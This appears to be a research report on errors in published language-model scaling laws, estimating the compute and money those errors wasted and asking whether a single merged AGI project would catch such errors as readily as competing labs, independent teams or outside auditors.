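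Training also helps agents replicate papers. Falck and colleagues trained a small agent, Faraday, to recreate figures from well-known papers within an hour on a seventh of one GPU. With GPT-5.5 as its coding tool, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of machine-learning tasks and 60% of tasks from other sciences. When an experiment was too large for the hour, the grading rewarded a faithful smaller version. That is sensible for most papers but risky for scaling laws, because shrinking the models can change the result.

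A successful reproduction wouldn't have exposed OpenAI's error. Porian and colleagues got nearly the same wrong exponent when they followed the 2020 setup, and an agent told to match the published number would have reported success. They found the error by changing the warmup and the parameter count, which the original had kept fixed. RECLAIM and Faraday's tasks reward agreement with the paper, so they don't measure whether an agent would think to try such changes.

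## What the errors cost in computing power

By the corrected Chinchilla formula, OpenAI's rule led the developers of four of the largest language models of 2020 to 2022 to use between 1.6 and 2.9 times as much training compute as they needed. The excess probably cost between $5 million and $11 million. The later errors wasted a much smaller share of each budget, but budgets had grown so much that the absolute amounts were comparable.

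### The excess-compute factor, worked through for GPT-3

The *excess-compute factor* is the compute a developer used divided by the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and tokens. A factor of 1 means no compute was wasted, and a factor of 2 means half was. Czech and colleagues call the wasted share of compute "Deadweight Compute Loss", which is 50% when the factor is 2.

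OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs. The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted to DeepMind's runs gives GPT-3 a size penalty of 0.0593 and a data penalty of 0.1321, so its predicted loss is 0.1913 above the floor of 1.8172. The best split of the same compute, about 53 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, would have lowered the predicted loss to 0.1751 above the floor.

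The remaining step is to convert that difference into compute. With the best split at every budget, the loss above the floor shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^−0.178. Inverting this gives

factor = ((L − E)/(L_best − E))^((α+β)/(αβ)) = (0.1913/0.1751)^5.61 ≈ 1.64.

A model with 41 billion parameters, trained on about 780 billion tokens, would have matched GPT-3 with 39% less compute.

GPT-3 had more than three times the best number of parameters, yet its loss was only 0.016 higher than it could have been. The curve of loss against model size is shallow near its lowest point, so even a large mistake in size raises the loss only slightly. But lowering the loss by even 0.016 through longer training takes a lot of compute.

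### Four models from the years of the 2020 rule

The table repeats the calculation for three other large models and for Chinchilla. It uses C ≈ 6ND throughout, which gives Gopher a slightly smaller compute budget than DeepMind's own count.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Best split of the same compute | Well-balanced model with the same loss | Excess-compute factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
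| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 53 billion, 1.0 trillion | 41 billion | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 67 billion, 1.2 trillion | 47 billion | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 89 billion, 1.6 trillion | 51 billion | 2.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 154 billion, 2.7 trillion | 117 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 73 billion, 1.3 trillion | 73 billion | 1.0 |

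Google announced PaLM a few days after DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of how much less compute models need over time, says Google probably trained PaLM before the Chinchilla scaling law existed.

The first four models together used about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOPs, of which about 2.0 × 10^24 was excess. PaLM accounts for just over half of the excess, despite its fairly low factor, because it used by far the most compute.

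### How uncertain the factors are

These factors depend heavily on the fitted constants. Czech and colleagues fitted the same formula to only the recovered Chinchilla runs below 10^21 FLOPs. With their constants, GPT-3's best size rises to about 88 billion parameters, and the factors fall to 1.2 for GPT-3, 1.4 for Gopher, 1.8 for Megatron-Turing and 1.2 for PaLM. DeepMind's printed formula, with its faulty fit and rounded exponents, errs in the other direction and gives GPT-3 a factor of 3.0.

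The formula from Besiroglu and colleagues is probably the most reliable for models this large because they didn't drop the largest runs. Still, a factor of 1.3 for GPT-3 wouldn't be surprising, but a factor of 3 would be hard to defend.

The form of the equation also adds uncertainty. When Videau and colleagues fitted DeepMind's formula to a smaller, L-shaped selection of the Farseer runs, its predictions of loss for the largest runs were off by almost 10% on average. The gap between GPT-3 and its best alternative is only 0.8% of the loss. Much of any error would cancel out because it would affect both models equally, but nobody knows how much.

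The estimate for Megatron-Turing may be too low. The model was trained on about 0.5 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits badly below about 0.4.

The four models also differed from those in DeepMind's experiments in their training text and design. The formula can estimate how much computing power the wrong split wasted, but not how good each model was.

### What the rule itself advised

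None of the four developers fully followed OpenAI's rule. For GPT-3's compute budget, the rule recommends 312 billion parameters and only 168 billion tokens, so GPT-3 was little more than half the recommended size. The next table extends the comparison to the largest Llama 3 model, which had a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. As before, it counts half of each budget as C_min, the measure of compute in OpenAI's rule.

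| Budget | Actual size | Size under the rule | Tokens under the rule | Actual factor | Factor under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 312 billion | 168 billion | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 440 billion | 191 billion | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 649 billion | 220 billion | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 1.4 trillion | 295 billion | 1.7 | 5.1 |
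| Llama 3 (largest) | 405 billion | 10.3 trillion | 614 billion | 1.07 | 12 |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* describes both GPT-3 and PaLM as close to OpenAI's advice. That is fair for GPT-3, but PaLM was trained on 1.44 tokens per parameter, about seven times as many as OpenAI's rule recommended. Hardware may have been a reason, since the rule called for a model with 1.4 trillion parameters at PaLM's budget, which would have needed many more chips just to hold it. By training a smaller model on more data, Google avoided most of the waste that the rule would have caused.

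The waste grows with compute because the rule's recommended model size moves further from the best one. Llama 3 was one of the largest training runs of 2024. With the same budget, a model built to the rule would have reached only the loss that a well-balanced run could reach with 3.2 × 10^24 FLOPs, slightly more than PaLM's budget in 2022.

The factor of 12 depends on how one reads the rule. Treating C_min as the whole budget, which would suit a run with very small batches, raises the recommended size to about 17 trillion parameters and the factor to 27. A range of 10 to 30 is reasonable, but the true factor could be higher because both models would train on far fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

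Llama 3's budget is also well past the point at which OpenAI's paper expected its own laws to break down.

### A published formula for the same waste

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, derived an equation for the compute saved by switching from OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 × C × (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512.

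The terms in brackets are the size and data penalties that follow from OpenAI's recommended split. The power of 6.512 converts their sum into the compute a well-balanced run would need. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the paper's compute level for 2023, the equation gives a 3.7-fold saving.

That figure is too high because Gundlach and colleagues used the constants printed in DeepMind's paper, including the rounded exponents, and applied OpenAI's rule to the whole budget instead of half of it. The next table shows the effect of correcting these choices one at a time.

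| Calculation | Factor at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs | Factor at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equation as published | 3.7 | 84 |
| Corrected Chinchilla constants | 2.3 | 27 |
| Corrected constants, half the budget as C_min | 1.5 | 12 |

At Llama 3's compute budget, DeepMind's faulty fit triples the estimate of how much computing power OpenAI's error wastes, because it exaggerates how much training on little text worsens a model's performance.

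*Algorithmic progress in language models* had earlier estimated the saving at 1.75 times for models at GPT-2's scale and 4 times at PaLM's. It compared the best split under each lab's loss formula, so its figures also apply to a developer who followed OpenAI exactly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which recipe many developers used, and say their calculation therefore isn't causal evidence.

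The inflated factor barely affects their main conclusion. They estimate that models became about 3,360 times more efficient in their use of compute between 2012 and 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and a factor of 3.7 to the better split. They got the 352 by dividing a larger measured gain by 3.7, so if the split contributed only a factor of 2.3, the transformer's factor rises to about 560 and the total stays the same.

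### The smaller cost of the later errors

Using DeepMind's faulty parametric fit to size a model at Chinchilla's compute budget would have made the model too small. The unrounded constants give a split of 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, with an excess-compute factor of 1.13. The printed constants give 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens, which raises the factor to 1.26. DeepMind avoided this waste because it didn't use that fit to size Chinchilla.

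Czech and colleagues estimate that Meta could have saved 6.5% of its compute on Llama 3, which means it used about 1.07 times as much as it needed. The formula refitted to DeepMind's runs gives the same factor, and its best split of about 620 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens is close to theirs. This agreement is encouraging because the two estimates come from different companies' experiments, but it may be partly luck, since Meta and DeepMind used different tokenizers and text.

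The Chinchilla model that DeepMind actually trained fits this pattern, with a factor of 1.0 under the corrected formula. Czech and colleagues' estimate of 37.9% waste for the recovered Chinchilla runs corresponds to a factor of 1.6, as high as GPT-3's, but it measures the computing power somebody would waste by fitting parabolas to the uncleaned points.

Both later errors wasted little computing power in relative terms because they changed the recommended model size by a factor of about two or less. OpenAI's rule was off by a factor of nearly six at GPT-3's budget and almost 17 at Llama 3's.

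The Llama 3 error was larger, however, when counted in operations. The 6.5% comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, more than the combined excess of GPT-3, Gopher, Megatron-Turing and PaLM.

### Converting the waste into dollars

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so outsiders have to estimate it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods. The first adds the value the hardware loses during training to the cost of electricity. The second multiplies the chip-hours by the price of renting the chips from a cloud provider, and gives figures about twice as high on average. The first is closer to what a company with its own chips pays.

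Neither method is precise. Cottier and colleagues give their hardware-based estimates a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the stated value for models trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on Google's TPU chips. They could check one estimate against Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, an imitation of GPT-3. The cost calculated from the logbook was $1.98 million, while the hardware method gave $700,000 and the cloud method $1.5 million.

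The higher prices in the next table come from Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time*, which lists $4.3 million for GPT-3, $6.4 million for Megatron-Turing and $12.4 million for PaLM. The PaLM figure fits the AI Index estimate of more than $12 million, reported in Silicon Republic's *The cost of training AI is surging, report warns*. The lower prices come from Epoch AI, except for GPT-3's. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development at $4 million and estimate that development typically takes 2.2 times as much compute as the final run, which leaves about $1.8 million for that run.

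| Model | Estimated training cost | Share of compute wasted | Cost of the waste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | $1.8 million to $4.3 million | 39% | $0.7 million to $1.7 million |
| Gopher | $0.6 million | 50% | $0.3 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | $4 million to $6.4 million | 66% | $2.6 million to $4.2 million |
| PaLM | $3 million to $12.4 million | 42% | $1.3 million to $5.2 million |

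The estimated total is between $5 million and $11 million. The prices and the factors are both uncertain, so the true figure could be $2 million or $40 million.

The Llama 3 waste was in the same range. At $2 per chip-hour and half speed, the whole run costs about $43 million, so 6.5% of it is $2.8 million. Tom's Hardware reported that the AI Index put the cost of Meta's then-latest flagship, presumably the same model, at $170 million, which would make the waste $11 million. Had Meta followed OpenAI's 2020 rule instead, it would have wasted at least 92% of the compute, worth at least $39 million by the first estimate or $156 million by the second.

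Small errors are becoming more expensive because training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the most expensive run by July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's final run at $40 million, so the most expensive run would have cost about $400 million. An error as small as Llama 3's would waste $26 million of that, more than twice the high estimate for the four early models combined.

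### The claim that a trillion dollars was wasted

*Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* translates the headline of the Chinese news article that spread the story of OpenAI's "bug" as claiming a trillion dollars of wasted compute. The highest estimate above is almost 90,000 times lower.

The gap is far too large for uncertain prices to explain. Epoch AI's estimates for ten large language models of 2021 and 2022, from Jurassic-1 to GPT-3.5, add up to about $15 million. Even if every estimate were five times too low, experiments quadrupled the compute and staff cost slightly more than the hardware, the total would be about $650 million, including the spending that was useful. A trillion dollars would pay for 2,500 training runs at the record price of 2026.

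The Chinese headline gives no currency, so "a trillion" may refer to computing power rather than money. The figure would still be wrong, because the four models' excess was about two trillion trillion operations. The number seems to have been chosen for effect.

### The cost of running oversized models

A model that is too large wastes compute in training and again every time somebody uses it. For the same loss, GPT-3 needed 4.3 times as much compute per token as the 41-billion-parameter alternative. The corresponding figures are 4.6 for PaLM, 5.9 for Gopher and about 10 for Megatron-Turing. Each model wasted proportionally much more compute in use than in training.

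Whether the waste from serving was also greater in total depends on how much people used the model. GPT-3's excess parameters added about 2.7 × 10^11 operations per token, so the waste from serving would overtake the waste from training after about 460 billion tokens. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) says that querying a model with the ability of GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022. At that price, 460 billion tokens would bring in about $9 million. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 for years, so serving may well have wasted more than training, but its usage records aren't public. Gopher was a research model that DeepMind never offered to the public, so its serving waste was probably small.

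By October 2024, a Google model with 8 billion parameters offered that level of ability for $0.07 per million tokens. Correcting OpenAI's rule explains only part of this 280-fold fall in price, a roughly fourfold saving for a model like GPT-3. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* says models shrank because of training far past the compute-optimal point, better data, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output. Cheaper chips and competition presumably also lowered the price.

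### Forecasts built on the wrong law

A wrong scaling law also misleads people planning future models. At Llama 3's computing budget, OpenAI's rule calls for 614 billion tokens and the corrected Chinchilla formula for about 10 trillion. A developer who planned from the first figure would have collected about a seventeenth of the text it needed and designed its chips and software for models with trillions of parameters.

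Performance forecasts were also inaccurate because, as Pearce and Song point out, OpenAI's formula relating loss to compute sets no minimum loss. For a model trained with 100 times GPT-3's compute, the formula's exponent of 0.057 predicts a loss 23% lower than GPT-3's, while the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss only 5% lower.

Researchers couldn't easily have told from past models which forecast was right. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the two laws have similar slopes between about 10^19 and 10^22 FLOPs and diverge strongly outside that range. About 80% of the models with known compute in its dataset fell between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOPs. The paper's own fit used a formula modeled on DeepMind's but gave an exponent of about 0.05, close to OpenAI's.

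Nobody has published an estimate of what these planning mistakes cost. The only documented figures concern the forecasts. For example, DeepMind's faulty constants change the predicted compute needed to approach the lowest possible loss by a factor of almost 200. Nobody paid for a training run of that size, but governments and investors use such forecasts, and an error in one could cost more than all the wasted training runs of 2020 to 2022.

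## What a single organization would have missed

For all seven errors with known delays, the first public correction came from outside the organization that published the mistake. Outsiders could make these corrections because several companies, universities and nonprofits were training models at the same time. Some current proposals would give the most advanced training runs to one organization and restrict them everywhere else.

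### Proposals for one project

Most of these proposals concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought is a research organization that studies how society could handle such systems. Its note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The note also considers the arguments for a merger. Competing companies have a reason to hurry and may neglect safety to do so. A single western project would have no western rival, although teams inside it might still race one another. It could also use all the participants' chips at once, and it would have fewer security systems for a spy to break into and more money to defend them.

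Alphabet, Google's parent company, tried a merger on a smaller scale in April 2023, when it combined DeepMind with Google's Brain team. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected the pooled talent and computing power to speed up progress, as Alba and Love (2023) reported. Jeff Dean, who had helped steer the work on PaLM, recalls in the interview *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that it seemed "silly to fragment our efforts and our compute". A year after the merger, in Google's *Building for our AI future*, Pichai credited it with accelerating the company's Gemini models.

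Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) sets out a plan modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Under the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, nine founding countries led by the United States would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Member countries would forbid any other training run above 10^27 FLOPs unless the project approved it. The author tentatively favors the plan over the alternatives but has become more hesitant since first writing it.

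European proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, are less exclusive. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues for pooling resources because competing in large AI models takes more investment than Europeans can manage separately. An earlier announcement, under the group's former name, ICFG, called for a budget of €35 billion and several lines of research at once. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens of the research network CAIRNE want a treaty-based center under public governance, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*. A European lab that competed with American and Chinese ones could add a critic of their scaling laws, unless it absorbed the Europeans who now do that work.

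Other calls for pooling in 2026 were looser. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he had always dreamed of labs collaborating scientifically as AGI approached (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) urged scientists to build an institutional response after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. In October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called for public ownership, which wouldn't necessarily mean a merger. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, though scholars often cite the Manhattan Project as a model for a national effort.

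### What the proposals offer critics

Forethought acknowledges that a single Western project would leave fewer people with the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. It suggests safeguards such as making the project more open about its capabilities and risk analyses, and limiting its legal powers. It also describes a project that would do only initial training and safety testing, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies.

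That arrangement would spread access to the models but probably wouldn't expose a bad scaling law. A company that received a finished model could test how well it worked, but it couldn't refit the law without data from the small training runs the project used to choose the model's size. Forethought also warns that a project could abandon its safeguards more easily than it could escape competition, because the safeguards would be a matter of policy.

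The Intelsat plan would give other governments a say. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, whose leaders could also shut down the project's data centers. Forethought's list of major decisions includes which lab to hire and when to deploy a model. The hired lab would presumably decide how large a model to train. A government that suspected a scaling exponent was wrong would need its own specialists and access to the training runs to make its case.

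The limit of 10^27 FLOPs is 26 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model, so outsiders could legally repeat every experiment behind the corrections so far. But the project could later change the limit, and outsiders would need its approval to check an error that appeared only above it.

The European plan relies on advisory boards, while CFG would leave final control to member countries. CFG's report also has a governance chapter covering transparency and public accountability. Running several lines of research would let the staff compare results, which might help them more than an advisory board.

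### A simple model of expected waste

Delay in finding an error is costly when training budgets are growing. For any month, the expected waste is

spending × share of compute wasted × chance that the error is still undetected,

and the total is the sum over all the months.

Suppose developers start out spending $1 million a year on models sized using an incorrect scaling law. Their spending grows 3.5-fold a year, and 40% of it is wasted, about the same share as for GPT-3 and PaLM. The waste totals $4.5 million if somebody corrects the law after 26 months, but $72 million if the correction takes twice as long. The total grows 16-fold because most of the spending happens near the end.

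Errors aren't found on a fixed schedule, so suppose instead that the chance of finding a surviving error is the same every month. The next table shows the result over five years if half of such errors are found within 26 months, as might happen with several labs, or within 52 months, as might happen with one.

| Assumed detection rate | Chance the error survives five years | Expected waste |
| --- | --- | --- |
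| Half found within 26 months | 20% | $45 million |
| Half found within 52 months | 45% | $86 million |
| None found | 100% | $167 million |

Halving the detection rate now only about doubles the expected waste. Even at the faster rate, one error in five goes undetected for five years, and by then annual spending is more than 500 times its starting level. Those errors account for three quarters of the expected waste in the first row.

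Both detection rates are assumptions. The 26 months is the median delay for the seven known errors, which leaves out errors that nobody has found. The 52 months is twice that, but there's no evidence that a single organization would take twice as long, and it could take much longer or less time.

Combining budgets would probably also increase the share of compute wasted, because OpenAI's rule gets worse as budgets grow. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that four models built strictly to the rule, with the budgets of GPT-3, Gopher, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM, would have wasted about 77% of their compute, and that one model with all four budgets would have wasted about 83%.

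The model also leaves out the savings from a merger. A single project that trained only PaLM would have saved the 1.7 × 10^24 FLOPs that went into the other three models, nearly as much as the 2.0 × 10^24 FLOPs that the four developers together wasted by splitting their compute badly between model size and training data. A merger could therefore have offset most of that waste, provided that the merged project didn't carry the error into a later, larger model.

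### What Google knew when it trained PaLM

Alphabet's labs provide the closest thing to a test of the question. In early 2022, DeepMind and Google's Brain team were separate labs with the same owner. The Brain team was building PaLM at about the time DeepMind was finding that models like it were far too large.

DeepMind's published warning probably came too late to help Google train PaLM. The PaLM paper (Chowdhery et al., 2022) reports that training took 1,200 hours on 6,144 of Google's chips and 336 hours on half as many, or at least 64 days in total. Google announced the model on April 4, 2022, so training must have started by the end of January. DeepMind didn't post the Chinchilla paper until March 29.

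The PaLM team knew about Chinchilla by the time it announced PaLM, six days after Chinchilla's publication. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* includes Chinchilla among the earlier models that PaLM outperformed on 28 of 29 tasks. The team had enough time to add Chinchilla's scores after they were published, so the comparison doesn't show that it knew about Chinchilla beforehand.

On April 12, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best use of PaLM's compute would have been to train a model with 140 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. Google had used 780 billion tokens. Following the advice would have required almost four times as much text, so Google would have needed the estimate while it was still planning the model and collecting data.

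There is little evidence about whether anyone at DeepMind gave such a warning privately. A commenter on the forum post *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* speculated that DeepMind might have let Google Brain waste millions of dollars of chip time. The commenter quoted an unnamed Google employee as saying that staff learned about such results from Twitter, like everyone else. The quote is secondhand, and the employee may have had nothing to do with PaLM.

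A company that had trained PaLM but not Chinchilla might not have noticed that PaLM was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a model like PaLM to beat Chinchilla despite this imbalance, because it used about five times as much compute. If PaLM had been the only new model of 2022, its record scores would have looked like support for building ever larger models. Only a comparison at equal compute could have shown how much better PaLM might have been.

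This case can be used to argue for or against a merger. If the two labs had already merged, PaLM's planners might have seen DeepMind's curves in time. But DeepMind might never have produced those curves, because Chinchilla took as much compute as its largest earlier model and would have competed with PaLM for chips. Dean says in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that the labs joined forces to work on a single model. This is efficient when the plan is right, but it leaves less compute for testing the plan.

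DeepMind's freedom to choose its own experiments and publish them seems to have been what mattered. Google benefited from this independence only after DeepMind published, in time for PaLM 2.

### Errors that insiders overlooked

DeepMind's faulty parametric fit is a clearer example of insiders missing a mistake. The Chinchilla paper had 22 authors, but they accepted a plausible explanation for why that fit conflicted with their other two methods, and the published conflict went unresolved for two years.

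The paper still contains a smaller error. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the text recommends more than 4.2 trillion tokens, while a nearby table gives 3.7 trillion. It doesn't affect the conclusions, but it shows that a large team of able researchers can publish conflicting figures a few lines apart.

Outsiders had the same paper for the same two years, though, so the faulty fit is weak evidence that they are better than insiders at spotting mistakes. But there are more of them, and only one has to be curious enough to redo the calculation. They also have less reason to accept a convenient explanation, and finding an error in a famous paper gives them a good publication.

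DeepMind's researchers overturned the rule published by their rival OpenAI, but left it to Epoch to correct their own fit. Diogo Almeida admits he missed the flaw in the 2020 law while working on closely related problems at OpenAI. These examples can't show how often insiders catch errors before publication.

The biggest difference between rival labs and a single organization may be motive. Forethought suggests that competition can encourage companies to scrutinize one another's systems and publish their safety work. Competition probably also helped correct scaling laws. By showing that the accepted rule was wrong, DeepMind could beat much larger models with one that was cheaper to run. In a single organization, the same finding would have embarrassed the colleagues who had planned the last model, and perhaps the managers about to approve the next one.

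### How a single project might have found out

DeepMind also provides the best evidence that a single lab can overturn a plan in which it has invested heavily, at least when the plan rests on somebody else's formula. It had built Gopher on the assumption that model size mattered most, and its own researchers then showed that Gopher was four times too large. Jack Rae, the first author of the Gopher paper, was also an author of the Chinchilla paper.

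As the waste grows, the error becomes only slightly easier to notice in the losses of a lab's largest models. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model built to OpenAI's rule with GPT-3's compute would have had a loss 0.037 above the best possible for that budget. At Llama 3's budget, the excess-compute factor is about four times as high, but the gap in loss rises only to 0.042. To see the gap at all, a lab would need a well-balanced model for comparison.

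The lab would have been much more likely to notice a failed forecast, because the error would have been too large to mistake for noise. OpenAI's formula predicted that a model built to OpenAI's rule with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have a loss 23% lower than GPT-3's. The corrected formula predicts a reduction of less than 4%.

Researchers can't tell why a forecast failed from the failure alone. Kaplan and colleagues had already offered an innocent explanation, that models might have learned all the reliable information in the text. A lone lab could have accepted this and concluded that larger training runs were no longer worthwhile. That could have been a more serious mistake than wasting compute, because it would have ended a line of research when much progress was still possible.

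A merged project would also have had more runs to compare, and with more chips it could have run the tests at intermediate scales that Hoffmann and colleagues lacked. But pooling the records of the four largest models of early 2022 would have helped little, since they had all trained on about the same amount of text. Somebody would still have had to plan a run that used a different amount.

Such a run would have been worth the money. Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, a little over half the compute Google wasted on PaLM alone. Porian and colleagues later traced the causes of OpenAI's error with about a thousandth of PaLM's total compute. A single project could easily have run either test if someone who controlled the chips had doubted the rule.

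### Separate teams inside one project

A single project could try to preserve disagreement by giving two teams the same question. Engineers have tested this idea in software, hoping that independently written programs would rarely fail together, so a vote among them would catch most errors.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program from the same specification. The program processed radar data for a simple missile-defense problem. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it and ran it on a million random inputs.

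The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The programs failed together because some parts of the problem were hard for many of the programmers, not because the programmers had copied one another.

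Second teams are still useful. On more than nine in ten of the inputs that caused any failure, only one program failed, so comparing programs would have exposed most of the mistakes. But the experiment rules out multiplying the programs' failure rates together as if their failures were independent.

The same reasoning applies to teams that check a scaling law. Suppose each team misses half of all errors on average. Two independent teams would both miss a quarter of all errors, and ten would all miss about one in a thousand. Now suppose 40% of errors are hard, and each team misses 95% of the hard ones and 20% of the rest. Each team still misses half of all errors on average, but two teams would both miss 38%, and ten would all miss 24%. These numbers are invented, but they show why adding an eleventh similar team helps so little.

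Scaling researchers have shared mistakes before. OpenAI kept flawed methods in its follow-up study, and several companies fitted parabolas. Teams in one project would probably share even more, including training software, default settings and a parameter-counting script. A second team could closely reproduce OpenAI's incorrect 0.73 unless it had to write its own code and choose its own warmup and batch sizes.

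Teams also need to be free to disagree. Two of the proposals leave some room for this. The Intelsat treaty would allow more than one contractor, and the European plan calls for several lines of research. Rival contractors would be more independent than two departments, particularly if each could lose the next contract to the other. But if each kept its methods secret to protect its position, the project would have the same problem Alphabet may have had in 2022.

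### Releasing the results of small runs

A project could instead let outsiders redo the analysis by publishing each run's parameters, tokens, compute and final loss, along with the settings and the counting rule. Epoch AI and Czech and colleagues reanalyzed runs from DeepMind and Meta with less information than that.

Released data is most useful for correcting mistakes in fitting, and less useful when all the runs share a bad setting. In the reconstruction of OpenAI's experiment, counting the output layer closed only a little over a third of the gap to the final exponent. That correction needs no new training, so someone with OpenAI's results could have made it. They could also have suspected the warmup, but would have had to train models to find out how much it mattered.

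A government project would probably resist releasing this data. The security case for a single project depends on keeping its work from rivals, and a good scaling law would help them use their own chips well. The project could compromise by publishing only the small runs, which are the basis of the law and include the models that poor settings harm most. This would still give rivals the law, but not the trained model, and they could already estimate much the same law with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

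### Auditors with the right to publish

Outside auditors could examine the runs that a project wanted to keep secret. To find errors like those in the published scaling laws, they would need the raw results, the code and some chips of their own. An auditor who could read only the final report would have seen OpenAI's smooth curves and had little reason to object.

Consider auditors with the power to order test runs before OpenAI trained GPT-3. They could train pairs of models with the same compute, one sized by OpenAI's rule and one much smaller model with more text. If the smaller one happened to have the best split, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts these gaps:

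| Compute for each model, relative to GPT-3 | Predicted gap in loss | Cost of one pair, relative to GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.015 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.028 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.037 | 200% |

The smallest pair would show about 40% of the full gap with a hundredth of the compute. One such test might not be conclusive, since repeated runs of a tiny model at OpenAI varied by about 0.05 in loss. The auditors could repeat it several times, then train one pair with a tenth of the compute budget to see whether the gap widened. In this example, following the rule would have wasted about two thirds of GPT-3's compute, so the tests would probably have saved more compute than they used. They would not be worthwhile for an error like Llama 3's, which may have wasted 6.5%.

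The right to publish matters partly because auditors make mistakes too. Derek Jones could challenge Epoch's refit only because Epoch had published it. Publication would also make it harder for the project's managers to shelve an unwelcome result, especially if the project couldn't choose or dismiss its auditors.

Auditors would still need somewhere to learn the work. The people who corrected the published laws had trained models or fitted scaling laws elsewhere, often at universities and small research groups. Future auditors could still learn in those places if a monopoly covered only the largest runs. If it also covered small runs, all auditors would eventually be former employees of the project they were auditing.
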